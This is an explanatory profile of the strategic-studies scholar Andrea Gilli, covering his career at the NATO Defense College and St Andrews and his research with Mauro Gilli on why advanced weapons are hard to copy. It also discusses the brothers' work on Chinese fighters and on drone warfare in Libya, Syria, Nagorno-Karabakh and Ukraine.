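# Andrea Gilli: career and main works on military technology, NATO and artificial intelligence

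## Education and career, from Turin to St Andrews

Andrea Gilli is an Italian scholar of strategic studies, the study of how states threaten and use force. He teaches at the University of St Andrews in Scotland and was previously a researcher at the NATO Defense College in Rome for several years. Most of his work concerns military technology, and he often examines who can copy new weapons or methods, who can use them, and how fast.

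Specialists call this the diffusion of military technology, meaning the spread of weapons, and the ability to make and use them, from one state or armed group to others. A state that pays to develop a new fighter aircraft gains a lead of decades if its rivals must repeat most of the work, but only a few years if they can take apart a captured aircraft or steal the drawings. A state also needs more than the weapon itself to fight with it. An air force that buys long-range drones still needs the bandwidth to carry their video and analysts to interpret it.

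In July 2014, Gilli and his twin brother, Mauro, published an article that used the case of suicide terrorism to weigh the American political scientist Michael Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity against the tactical incentives of armed groups. Horowitz defines adoption capacity as the money and organisational ability that an actor needs to take up a military innovation. His theory predicts that innovations spread more slowly, and to fewer actors, when they are expensive and force an army to reorganise than when they are cheap and fit existing habits. The article is the oldest of the selected publications that the University of St Andrews lists for Andrea Gilli.

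Gilli came to the question through the arms industry. The fullest record of his career up to 2022 is in two of his own CVs on the Italian defence ministry's website. Universities and institutes confirm the main entries.

Gilli earned his first degree, in political science, from the University of Turin in December 2005 and a master's in international relations from the London School of Economics in 2007. Around this time he also worked for a few months as an analyst at the Istituto Bruno Leoni, a free-market think tank in Turin, and interned at the Italian consulate in Los Angeles. In 2008 he interned in Vienna at the organisation that prepares for the treaty banning nuclear tests and, from September to December, in the research division of the NATO Defense College, which hired him as a senior researcher ten years later.

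He studied at the European University Institute, a postgraduate university outside Florence that European governments run jointly, where he received a Master of Research in June 2010 and a PhD in June 2014. In between, he was an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, from January to July 2011, and a visiting fellow at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington in early 2012. From May 2012 to July 2013 he held fellowships at the EU Institute for Security Studies in Paris, the EU's research agency for foreign and defence policy. He co-led that institute's task force on European military capabilities in 2013, according to E-International Relations' *Author profile*. From July 2013 to April 2014 he was a visiting scholar at Columbia University's Saltzman Institute. According to the Saltzman Institute, he also advised the EU Military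 Committee, made up of the member states' chiefs of defence, for the European Council of December 2013.

Gilli was already studying the arms industry in October 2012, when *Cause Conseguenze e Prospettive della Fusione tra EADS e BAE Systems* (Gilli, 2012) examined the merger that EADS, the parent company of Airbus, was negotiating with the British arms maker BAE Systems. The talks collapsed that month.

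### The thesis on European arms cooperation

In *Unipolarity, technological change and arms manufacturing*, Gilli (2014) set out to explain why states produce some weapons jointly and others domestically. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, for example, designed and built the Eurofighter combat aircraft together, while France left the project and built its own, the Rafale.

The end of the Cold War left the United States as the only great power, which is the "unipolarity" of the title, and left Europe without a pressing threat. Gilli argued that these stable conditions gave European governments an incentive, stronger in some countries than in others, to put jobs at home and arms sales abroad ahead of military capability in their defence policy. Such a government joins a common project when it helps the country's own firms to sell, and stays out when partners would only take a share of the work.

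Gilli argued that whether partners help depends on how technology has recently changed the market. He distinguished four kinds of change, drawing on research in management and industrial organisation.

| Kind of change | Position of the national arms industry | What governments tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary: steady, linear improvement | Cooperation could only harm domestic firms and jobs | Build alone |
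| Modular: new and extremely advanced components | Firms need those components to compete in world markets | Cooperate |
| Architectural: a fairly large change from outside the industry | Firms lose ground in export markets | Cooperate |
| Radical: a revolutionary innovation | The firm that sets the dominant design will lead the market | Build alone |

On this scheme, partnerships form when a weapon is moderately new, because national firms then need help to go on selling, and are scarce when it is either barely or radically new. Gilli expected governments to find it hard to start joint work on a wholly new kind of weapon, even though there are few established producers to protect, because each government would want its own firms to set the design that later makers have to follow.

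Gilli tested the theory on three case studies, using industry statistics, the specialist press and interviews. The theory's weak point is that someone has to judge whether each change was architectural or radical, usually already knowing which governments cooperated. With only three cases, a single different judgement could weaken the theory's fit with the evidence. The claim about motives also reflects its period. Gilli defended the thesis on 11 June 2014, less than three months after Russia annexed Crimea, and a Europe that fears attack has much stronger reasons to care about capability than it had in the two decades before the annexation.

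In 2015 the thesis won the joint PhD prize of the European Defence Agency, the EU body that promotes common arms projects, and the Egmont Institute, a think tank in Brussels. Eunews' *All’italiano Andrea Gilli il premio per la ricerca sulla difesa europea* (2015) reported the prize in May. It included €2,000 and a chance to present the research at the agency's annual conference in November. In the Egmont Institute's *The 2015 EDA-Egmont PhD Prize awarded* (2015), the chair of the jury, Sven Biscop, praised Gilli for showing that cooperation is "most difficult where intuitively one would expect it to be most evident". Gilli's CV lists the thesis with "European Armaments Cooperation" in the title instead of "arms manufacturing".

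The jury chose the thesis unanimously from only eight entries. Few people judged such work, and Antonio Missiroli, director of the EU Institute for Security Studies, sat on both the prize jury and the board that had examined the thesis.

Antonio Calcara, who later wrote with Gilli on drones, won a prize in 2019 for a thesis on the same subject. Calcara (2019) compared the Eurofighter, the NH-90 helicopter, the A400M transport aircraft and the founding of the European Defence Agency, using 30 interviews and written sources. He concentrated on the preferences of the British, French, German and Italian governments, whereas Gilli had begun with technology and markets.

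### Prague, Leonardo and the United States

Gilli's first academic post after his doctorate was a fellowship at the Center for Security Studies of Metropolitan University Prague, from October 2014 to September 2016. Over nearly the same period, he was an external adviser to the board of directors of Leonardo, Italy's largest arms company, called Finmeccanica until 2016. He took on that role in May 2014, a month before he defended a thesis about the industry in which Leonardo competes. Advising a board shows a scholar how companies weigh decisions that outsiders mostly have to infer, but it also ties the scholar to one of the firms under study, which is relevant when reading Gilli's work on European arms production.

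He moved to California to be a post-doctoral fellow at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation from October 2016 to June 2017, and has since described himself as an affiliate. In his last months there he was also a mentor for Hacking for Defense, a course in which student teams work on problems from American defence and intelligence agencies.

In August 2017 he joined a study of Asia-Pacific strategy at the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. The office compares the long-term military prospects of the United States and its rivals, considering how their strengths and weaknesses interact as well as how many ships or aircraft each has. Gilli finished in September according to his longer CV, or in October according to the shorter one, which the Italian Ministry of Defence also holds. He later published on net assessment at the NATO Defense College.

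The Pentagon study took place during a longer fellowship, from July 2017 to September 2018, in the International Security Program of Harvard University's Belfer Center. Harvard confirms this post and the one at Stanford in *Former ISP Fellow Andrea Gilli and Co-author Mauro Gilli Win AWC Article* (Lynch, 2020), which reports a prize for the brothers' article on why China had not caught up with American military technology. The journal *International Security* had published the article a few months after Gilli left Harvard.

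### The NATO Defense College

By then Gilli was back in Rome. The NATO Defense College is the alliance's school for senior officers and officials. NATO opened it in Paris in 1951, on the initiative of Dwight Eisenhower, the alliance's first supreme commander, and moved it to Rome in 1966. Its best-known programme, the Senior Course, prepares officers, diplomats and civil servants from member and partner countries for NATO posts or NATO-related work at home. A research division publishes studies and organises meetings for the alliance's staff and outside scholars. Its researchers work close to policy but do not make it, and in their papers they express their own views rather than the alliance's.

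Gilli joined the research division as a senior researcher in October 2018 and headed its Future of Warfare programme. One of his first projects, also in 2018, was a workshop on artificial intelligence. He also looked after the college's visiting scholars and, from 2019 to 2022, was academic coordinator of a workshop for early-career nuclear strategists. The college ran it with the Nuclear Policy Directorate at NATO headquarters, and NATO's then Deputy Secretary General took part. The workshop was meant partly to train a new generation, because NATO still relies on nuclear deterrence but nuclear strategy had lost much of its academic following after the Cold War.

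Another of his workshops, "Conceptual Futures: NATO Ghost Strategy to 2030", was meant to gather ideas for a new Strategic Concept, the document in which the allies state what NATO is for and what threatens it. The existing one dated from 2010, and Gilli writes that when he planned the workshop, the prevailing opinion was that the alliance should not reopen it. A week before the participants met, he writes, the Secretary General set up a group to reflect on NATO's future, including the Strategic Concept. The pandemic then forced him to postpone a second session three days before it was due.

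The reflection on NATO's future became the NATO 2030 process. From May to November 2020, Gilli was the research division's consultant to the initiative, working in the policy planning unit at headquarters in Brussels. He organised workshops on new technologies for the initiative's group of experts and its panel of young leaders. The process led towards the new Strategic Concept that the allies adopted in June 2022. His CV is evidence of his involvement, but not of how much of what he proposed reached the final text.

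He took on smaller assignments in the same years. In the summer of 2019 he sat on a "red team", a group that attacks a plan to find its faults, for a NATO study of new ways to finance the alliance. He coordinated a course on decision-making and leadership for the Italian Air Force in Florence until May 2020, and from January 2021 taught strategic studies part-time at LUISS, a private university in Rome. The Italian foreign ministry gave him research grants of €10,000 in 2020 for work on drones in the Middle East and €20,000 in 2021 for a project on European strategic autonomy, the idea that Europe should be able to act militarily without the United States.

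The NATO Defense College's *Andrea Gilli* page lists sixteen publications from this part of his career. Besides weapons, they cover nuclear policy, 5G networks, the pandemic, officer education and the first lessons of the war in Ukraine. Several are short papers for busy officials, so readers should not expect the archival work and testing of rival explanations found in his journal articles.

### St Andrews and current roles

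Gilli was still in Rome in June 2022, when he last updated the longer CV. In *Future Warfare*, a set of slides from April 2025, he introduced himself as a lecturer at the University of St Andrews (Gilli, 2025).

Sources disagree about his rank at St Andrews. The CDA Institute's *Andrea Gilli*, a September 2025 biography from a Canadian defence think tank, lists him as Lecturer in Strategic Studies, as do most other profiles. The NATO Defense College Foundation's *Andrea Gilli* lists him as Professor of Strategic Studies. In British universities, a lecturer is usually near the start of a permanent academic career, while a professor holds the highest grade. The staff page of the university's war-studies institute, ISWS's *People*, suggests that he was not a professor, since in November 2026 it gave his title as "Dr." and used "Professor" for colleagues with chairs.

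Lecturer is the best-supported title for Gilli, and it is still the one given in *Andrea Gilli*, his profile at the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI) in Rome, which lists his publications up to July 2026. "Dr." would also suit a senior lecturer, one grade higher. Translation may explain the confusion, since Italians commonly address university teachers of any grade as *professore*. Piccioli (2026), who interviewed him in October 2026 for *Theory of Victory, cosa c’è davvero di nuovo nella strategia Nato*, used the safer word *docente* (teacher).

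Besides his university post, Gilli is a senior adviser to the office of Italy's Undersecretary of State for Defence, a junior minister. He is also an expert mentor for NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which supports start-ups developing technology the alliance's armed forces could use. The Istituto Affari Internazionali lists DIANA as a current affiliation, though the NATO Defense College Foundation lists it as a past one. He is a non-resident fellow of the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University in Milan, according to the institute's page on him, and has kept a similar tie to the NATO Defense College. He also comments on Italian and NATO defence policy, including policy carried out by some of the people he advises.

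### Collaborators

Gilli rarely publishes research alone, and his most frequent co-author by far is his twin brother, Mauro. Mauro took his doctorate in political science at Northwestern University, held a fellowship at Dartmouth College and by 2020 was a senior researcher in military technology at ETH Zurich. Of the ten selected publications that the University of St Andrews lists for Andrea, nine also name Mauro. The tenth, *Before Vegetius* (2024), a policy brief on European defence, is listed under Andrea's name only, but its title page also names Mauro and Niccolò Petrelli, an Italian scholar of strategy. The joint articles don't show which twin contributed which ideas, so the arguments in them belong to both.

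The other co-authors vary by subject. Calcara, Ivan Zaccagnini and Raffaele Marchetti, a professor of international relations at LUISS, worked with the brothers on drones. Costantino Pischedda, a political scientist who studies civil wars, joined them for an article on the weapons of guerrilla forces. Three ocean and climate scientists, Antonio Ricchi, Aniello Russo and Sandro Carniel, worked with them on a study of submarine detection in warming seas. Two economists, Andrea Asoni and Tino Sanandaji, joined them for a study of who enlists in the American military. Gorana Grgić, a specialist in international security, wrote with them about NATO's plans for combining land, sea, air, space and cyber operations, and Alessandro Marrone of the Istituto Affari Internazionali wrote with them about the history of air power.

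## Why advanced weapons are hard to copy: the 2019 study of China

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that copying American weapons had become too slow and costly to give China a short cut to catching up with the United States. The article appeared in the winter 2018/19 issue of *International Security*, and Lynch reported in 2020 that it had won the America in the World Consortium's award for the best research article on American foreign policy and grand strategy. Part of the argument probably began with Mauro, whose doctoral thesis, *The Struggle For Military-Technological Superiority* (2015), dealt with complexity, systems integration and the difficulty of imitation.

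The brothers disputed a common assumption in international relations that latecomers have an easier time than pioneers. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the "advantage of backwardness". A latecomer doesn't have to pay for the original research or repeat the failed experiments, and can spend the savings on improving the design. Many scholars and officials have since added that globalisation, commercial electronics with military uses and cyber espionage make copying even easier. Analysts at CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did.

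The brothers asked why any state pays to innovate if copying is so easy. Their answer also challenges realists, who explain world politics by states' search for security. As The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019) noted, realists have long assumed that military technology spreads fairly smoothly among great powers.

### How complexity protects the leader

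A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Each new part can interfere with many others, so much of the difficulty now is in systems integration, or making all the parts work together reliably. In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, Mauro gave the example of a flawless component that corrodes prematurely because of an electrochemical effect from the part beside it.

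Small errors also do more damage than they used to. A variation of a tenth of a millimetre can disrupt a jet engine. Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that send very little radar energy back to the enemy, but three loose screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can undo this.

An imitator therefore needs laboratories, test sites, machine tools and experienced workers close to the leader's standard before it can use what it learns. The brothers call this absorptive capacity. In the early twentieth century, civilian industry could supply most of it. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Civilian factories help much less today, because they rarely need the precision that weapons require. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but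 Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Japan had an advanced electronics industry and decades of joint weapons production with the United States, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was developed from, and cost at least twice as much.

An imitator with money and machines is still short of tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and do not fully write down. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may recognise that one design is easier to build than another without being able to explain why. Large projects also spread this knowledge across many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could pass on only a fraction of what a rival needs.

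For these reasons, the brothers doubt that a rival can get very far by reverse engineering, or working out how to build a product by dismantling or studying a finished example. Engineers who dismantle a jet can measure its parts, but they cannot see how its software works or why the designers chose one alloy over another. Mauro told Gady that stolen blueprints may be out of date, contain instructions that outsiders cannot follow, or leave out how to produce a material.

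Even a weapon's original maker can lose the knowledge needed to build it. The United States took ten years and more than $90 million to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because few records survived and almost all the experts had left. The brothers also cite a 2017 study of restarting production of the F-22, an American stealth fighter, which had ended in 2011. The restart would have cost $10 billion, about a quarter of the procurement cost of the whole fleet. Fogbank is clearer evidence of lost knowledge, because restarting production also requires new tools and suppliers.

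### The Dreadnought and the J-20

The brothers tested the argument on two rising powers that tried to match the leading weapon of their day. Imperial Germany copied the Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, and China built the J-20 to match the F-22.

| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 1890–1916 | 1991–2018 |
| Economic growth | 88% | 3,092% (to 2017) |
| Military spending | Doubled | Rose from $23 billion to $228 billion (to 2017) |
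| Access to the leader's technology | Limited, and little used | Very wide, through espionage, trade and foreign partners |
| Result | Comparable ships in three to five years | A fighter still inferior after about twenty years |

Andrea and Mauro Gilli chose China because it should have found copying easier than imperial Germany did. China had a faster-growing economy and more foreign investment, and it had stolen far more information. If globalisation and espionage do not make imitation easy for China, they are unlikely to make it easy for a country with fewer advantages.

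The Dreadnought's turbines and long-range guns made every earlier battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its naval programme, had obstructed research on turbines and resisted more capable ships because of their cost. Yet by 1910–11 German firms were making modern turbines. Krupp's 6-inch armour was about as effective as British 8-inch plate. At Jutland in 1916, the most important naval battle of the First World War, 2.3% of German shells hit, compared with 2.45% of British ones.

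China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and its hackers later took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. The J-20 entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the project began.

Comparing Germany's three to five years with China's twenty exaggerates the change, because even the country that invents a modern fighter takes decades to develop it. A better measure is how much time copying saved. The F-22 also took about twenty years, so by these dates copying saved China almost no time.

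The brothers' best evidence is China's difficulty in making jet engines. China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on developing an engine for its combat aircraft. The one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and an anonymous source said in 2018 that engineers still had not found the main cause. China put the J-20 into service with older, weaker engines that could not fly efficiently at supersonic speed (supercruise). At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian engines. Older aircraft had also had engine trouble. At one point, the engines of the J-11, China's version of the Russian Su-27, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original.

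The evidence on electronics is thinner. The brothers had little information about the J-20's radar or the software that combines data from its sensors. They reasoned that these were probably behind as well, because there were reported faults in the aircraft's flight-control software, which is easier to write. They also treated the J-20's canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, as a sign of poor stealth design. Chinese designers may instead have accepted a larger radar reflection in return for better handling.

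The brothers put China's saving on each aircraft at 14 to 20 per cent, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 per cent. Aircraft prices are also a poor measure of how much copying saves, because the largest savings should be in research and development.

### Horowitz, Farley and other critics

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal that autumn, and the brothers replied. The brothers had quoted Horowitz among the scholars who think weapons are easy to copy. He had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and warned that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable".

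Horowitz and the brothers had already argued over suicide bombing. Horowitz tested his theory of adoption capacity on 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which had used suicide attacks. He expected younger groups to be more flexible, and found that they were more likely to adopt the tactic. In 2014 the brothers objected that he had counted every group's age from its founding to 2006, even if the group had lasted only a year. They proposed instead that groups adopt suicide attacks when a well-armoured enemy is hard to hit by other means, and found more adoption among groups that fought armies with more armoured vehicles per soldier. Horowitz replied that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, and that the vehicle data stopped in 2001, before the decade when the tactic was used most. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity"* (2015), the brothers admitted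 that their measure was imperfect. They added that 18 of the 41 adopters had formed after the attacks of September 2001, so those groups may have copied a tactic that was common at the time, whether or not they were flexible. Their criticism of Horowitz's measure is more convincing than the support for their own explanation. They did not reject his theory altogether, and drew on it in their work on drones.

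Mauro told Gady that the most common objection to the China article was that a state with enough political will can manage to copy advanced weapons. He answered that political will and money can't replace experience, and that China had been working on this type of jet engine since the 1980s. According to Andrea, the objections came mostly from political scientists, while engineers, defence managers and military staff largely agreed with the argument.

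Robert Farley, a professor who debated the article with the brothers in The Diplomat, objected that China might trail the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. The brothers replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place may be worth little, because a stealth aircraft has to evade sensors that keep improving, and a minor defect can make it detectable. They also pointed out that stealth had spread slowly. A Soviet physicist had published the scientific explanation in 1962, yet only the United States had fielded a fighter like the F-22 or a bomber like the B-2. Their answer is good if the J-20 has to fight an F-22, but weaker if China uses the J-20 against neighbours with older aircraft and radars, where a second-best stealth fighter could still be a large advantage.

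Gady asked whether China needed to copy expensive platforms, since a missile costing around a million dollars might threaten a $13 billion aircraft carrier. Mauro called the objection valid, but said China was also building carriers, fighters and attack submarines, which would be a waste of money if China thought missiles were enough.

### Chinese combat aircraft since 2019

The brothers argued only that a rising power can't catch up at a fraction of the cost and time that the leader spent. "We are not claiming that China or other countries are destined to fail", they wrote. A successful Chinese fighter would therefore refute their claim only if copying had made it quick or cheap to develop. They expected artificial intelligence and robotics to make copying harder still.

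Cliff (2021), in *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology*, measured the gap by the dates when comparable aircraft became operational. China's J-10 arrived in 2006, 27 years after the American F-16, but the J-20 arrived only 12 years after the F-22. The smaller gap is consistent with the brothers' thesis and their own dates. If both stealth fighters took about twenty years to develop, China finished 12 years later mainly because it started later. It would then have gained little time by copying and worked about as fast as the United States. If China begins its next fighter when the Americans begin theirs, it could finish at the same time without copying anything.

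It may now be doing so. In late December 2024, Andrew Erickson (2024) described a large, crewed Chinese aircraft with three engines and no tail, which analysts call the J-36. Leaving out the tail removes a major source of radar reflections. Some observers class the aircraft as a sixth-generation fighter, one generation beyond the F-22 and J-20, while others see it as a regional bomber. A year later CAPSS (2025), an Indian air-power institute, expected China's air force to be the first to fly a sixth-generation fighter and concluded that observers had underestimated China's ability to design new aircraft. It also reported that the Pentagon's 2024 assessment of Chinese military power had rated China's drones comparable to American ones and noted progress in air-to-air missiles, electronic warfare, bombers and fifth-generation fighters.

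This does not show that copying is easy, because the brothers argued that a rival must first build up its own industry and experience through long trial and error, and China has now had three decades of that. But Andrea also told Gady that the American defence industry would not lose its advantage "anytime soon", and that forecast looks much less safe than it did in 2019. Doubt remains about China's engines and software, where the brothers found the worst problems, and pictures of a new airframe reveal little about either. The aircraft may have three engines because that suits its weight, or because China had no pair powerful enough.

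Opinions of the J-20 still differ. Asia Times' *The Myth of Russia and China's Peer Stealth Threat* (2025) called its stealth unproven but estimated that China might have as many as 300 in service. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter* ranked it below the F-22 and F-35, but cited James Anderson, a former acting head of policy at the Pentagon, who believes that espionage saved China time and resources. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) drew on the brothers' article to argue that stolen designs would hardly be enough to build an equally advanced aircraft. Anderson and the brothers could both be right, since theft could have saved years on a project that still took twenty. Nobody outside China knows how long the J-20 would have taken without the stolen data.

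The size of a fleet of 300 also matters, though the article focused on quality and largely left quantity aside. In *The Arsenal of Democracy*, Freymann and Halem (2025) argue that the margin of deterrence against China is shrinking because American and allied industry cannot produce and sustain advanced weapons fast enough, rather than because American innovation has failed. If they are right, the United States could keep the better fighter for years and still lose much of its military advantage.

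## Drones, submarines and guerrilla weapons: who gains from new technology

In the early 2010s many scholars and officials expected military drones, aircraft with no pilot on board, to spread quickly because they seemed cheap, fairly simple and full of parts that anyone could buy. They expected weak states and armed groups to gain a kind of air power that only rich countries had been able to afford, and governments to go to war more readily because they could attack without risking a pilot. Andrea Gilli disputed this in *Should We Fear the Proliferation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles?*, a talk at Columbia University's Saltzman Institute. He and Mauro Gilli then made the full case in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), published in the journal *Security Studies*.

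The brothers drew on management research to distinguish two difficulties for a country that wants its own drones. It needs an advanced arms industry to design and build them (the "platform challenge"), and it needs communications links, command posts, trained crews and people to interpret the footage to use them (the "adoption challenge"). Cheap components ease only part of this, because a state that buys all the parts still has to integrate them into a working aircraft and build an organisation to operate it.

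Gilli and Gilli concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated, and so was the belief that globalisation redistributes military power. In an extract for a wider audience, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, they added that drones were unlikely to make wars between countries more common. The brothers' *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) answered the charge that the United States had undermined international stability by developing drones. Their theory allows for exceptions, since a drone that is easy to build and needs little support should spread fast.

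In 2019 Mauro Gilli said that the debate about drones had almost faded. It revived the next year, when Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to help defeat Armenia and commentators called the drones a "magic bullet".

### What would count as a revolution

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, published in *International Security*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) criticized believers in a drone revolution for relying on anecdotes. They turned the belief into three claims and worked out what each implied. The article covered drones weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off, mainly the medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) type that can circle for many hours, such as Turkey's Bayraktar TB2.

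| Claim | What would support it | What the authors expected instead |
|---|---|---|
| Drones favour the attacker | Few losses, successful strikes on defended territory, or systematic destruction of air defences | Results depend on the skill and equipment of both sides |
| Drones help the weak | The weaker side relies on them more, especially when close to defeat | The stronger side uses them more, because it has the supporting equipment |
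| Drones make close combat obsolete | Ground fighting and soldiers' skill matter less | Troops can still hide, especially in cities, so close combat continues |

The test on close combat favours sceptics, because infantry still fought at close range even after machine guns, tanks and aircraft had profoundly changed war. The claims about attackers and the weak are fairer tests, because drones could plausibly have met them.

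### How aircraft and air defences hunt each other

The authors built on work by the American political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied how armies survived the huge increase in firepower just before the First World War. Soldiers learned to take cover, spread out, move in small groups and use supporting fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Biddle calls these methods the "modern system" and argues that mastery of them explains who has won land battles since.

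According to Calcara and colleagues, air warfare changed in a similar way from the 1960s, when radar and guided missiles became good enough to hit most things an operator could see. A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, which showed that flying very high no longer kept an aircraft safe. In the 1973 war, Israel lost fifty aircraft in three days.

Since then, each side has tried to find the other without revealing itself. Gilli and his co-authors call this the hider-finder competition, an idea they adapted from a history of submarine warfare. A radar has to send out energy to search the sky, and the signal reveals its position. Enemy aircraft can then jam it or fire a missile that homes in on the signal. The crew can switch the radar off, but then it detects nothing, so a good crew transmits briefly, moves and hides again. A strong defence also combines many radars and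 several kinds of missile, so that an aircraft flying under one layer comes within range of another.

Aircraft have the harder job because they stand out against an empty sky, have almost no cover and can survive little damage. To get through air defences, an air force has to find the radars, send decoys so that their crews switch them on, jam or destroy the ones it finds, and fly through the gap before it closes. A MALE drone can do little of this alone because it is slow, turns poorly and depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

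In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined the engineering and found that small size, low speed and low flight helped large drones evade radar much less than many people had assumed, partly because these drones aren't very small. A TB2 has a wingspan of 12 metres, wider than an F-16's. They also argued that better sensors and computing would strengthen future air defences as well as future drones.

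### Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

The *International Security* article examined three wars that commentators had cited as proof of a revolution. In Libya, two fairly weak forces fought over Tripoli in 2019 and 2020. The Government of National Accord held the capital with Turkey's support, while the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Egypt helped General Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army. Observers recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes between April and November 2019, and the UN's envoy called the conflict "the largest drone war in the world".

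Turkey gave the Libyan government twelve TB2s between May and July 2019, but Haftar's forces used Russian-made Pantsir air defence systems to destroy nearly all of its drones within months. In November Turkey sent surface-to-air missiles and KORAL, an electronic warfare system that jammed Haftar's radars, which allowed the government's drones to operate again. In May 2020 Haftar's crews learned to leave their radars off and aim with optical sensors. They shot down several more drones, but too late to save his campaign. By the middle of 2020 the government had lost 22 of its 24 drones, and Haftar had lost between a third and a half of his.

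Libya supports the theory well, because the government flew the same type of drone throughout and its results changed with the air defences and jamming around it. It is less clear that drones did nothing for the weaker side. The government was losing until Turkey intervened, and Gilli and his co-authors accept that the government's later drone strikes helped to shift the balance. Drones therefore did help a weak side, provided a strong ally supplied everything else.

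In Syria, Russian air defences disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020. Turkey had much more success against the Syrian army around Idlib in early 2020. Its forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed Syrian radars, and used drones both to attack and to direct artillery. When the Syrians stopped using mobile phones and sent messages on paper instead, Turkey abruptly lost its advantage. Gilli and his co-authors also asked why the Syrian government, which came close to collapse, had dropped more than 80,000 barrel bombs and used chemical weapons if effective drones were so cheap and easy to get.

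The 44-day war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over the territory of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 is harder for them to explain. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed about sixty air defence systems early in the war, close to what believers in a revolution would predict. The authors attribute this to Armenia's weakness. Most of its systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and they shared data so badly that short-range units sometimes detected drones flying too high for them to hit and could not pass the target to another unit.

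Azerbaijan exploited this by flying old An-2 biplanes by remote control towards the Armenian lines as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, Azerbaijan attacked the radars with missiles and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Armenia shot down only two TB2s. It later brought in better Russian-made missiles and jammers, which reduced the drones' success, but they were too few and came too late.

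Azerbaijan was also the stronger side, spending $2.2 billion on defence in 2020 against Armenia's $638 million. It still had to fight on the ground. About 400 of its special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to attack the town of Shusha. Fog kept the drones away, and the soldiers fought for the streets with rockets, portable missiles and artillery. Armenia surrendered soon after the town fell.

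All this fits the theory, but after a war it is easy to explain the success or failure of drones by how competent the defenders were. To avoid circular reasoning, analysts would have to rate the defences before the fighting starts. The authors worked afterwards, from news reports and open sources, and admitted that their evidence was not definitive.

They also applied their weight limit unevenly. They set out to study drones above 600 kilograms but counted the loss of small reconnaissance drones in Syria as evidence that drones are vulnerable. The Israeli loitering munitions that did some of the damage in Nagorno-Karabakh were well below the limit too.

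### Large and small drones in Ukraine

The article came out in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It warned that drones alone would not make up for a disadvantage in conventional weapons, and recommended that powers send air defences, electronic warfare systems and skilled crews to allies facing drone attacks.

The war in Ukraine soon supported their argument about large drones. Ukraine reportedly had twenty TB2s, which helped to stop columns of Russian vehicles in the first days. Calcara and colleagues reported in their study of radar that Russia shot down eight or nine of them in the first part of the war. They quoted a Ukrainian pilot who considered the TB2s "almost useless" once Russia had built up its air defences. An article on Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, applied the same reasoning to the Gray Eagle, a larger American drone. A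 Ukrainian pilot estimated a 90 per cent chance that Russia would shoot one down.

Both armies then turned to much smaller machines. The best known is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into a target by watching its camera feed. It needs no runway and costs hundreds of dollars instead of millions, so an army can afford to lose most of those it launches. Calcara and colleagues had left small drones out of their radar study because short range and light payloads limited them, "at most, to the tactical level".

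That judgement looks weaker now, because thousands of small tactical effects can change how a whole army fights. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College's press, describes a "mass effect". An army needs to gather troops to take or defend ground, but cheap drones now find and kill troops who gather. Units have to scatter, come together briefly to take an objective and scatter again. The journalist Stephen Kinzer goes further in *Drones are blowing up old assumptions about US foreign policy*, arguing that cheap drones have "democratized" war. He points to Russia's failure to impose its will on Ukraine and America's failure to crush Iran.

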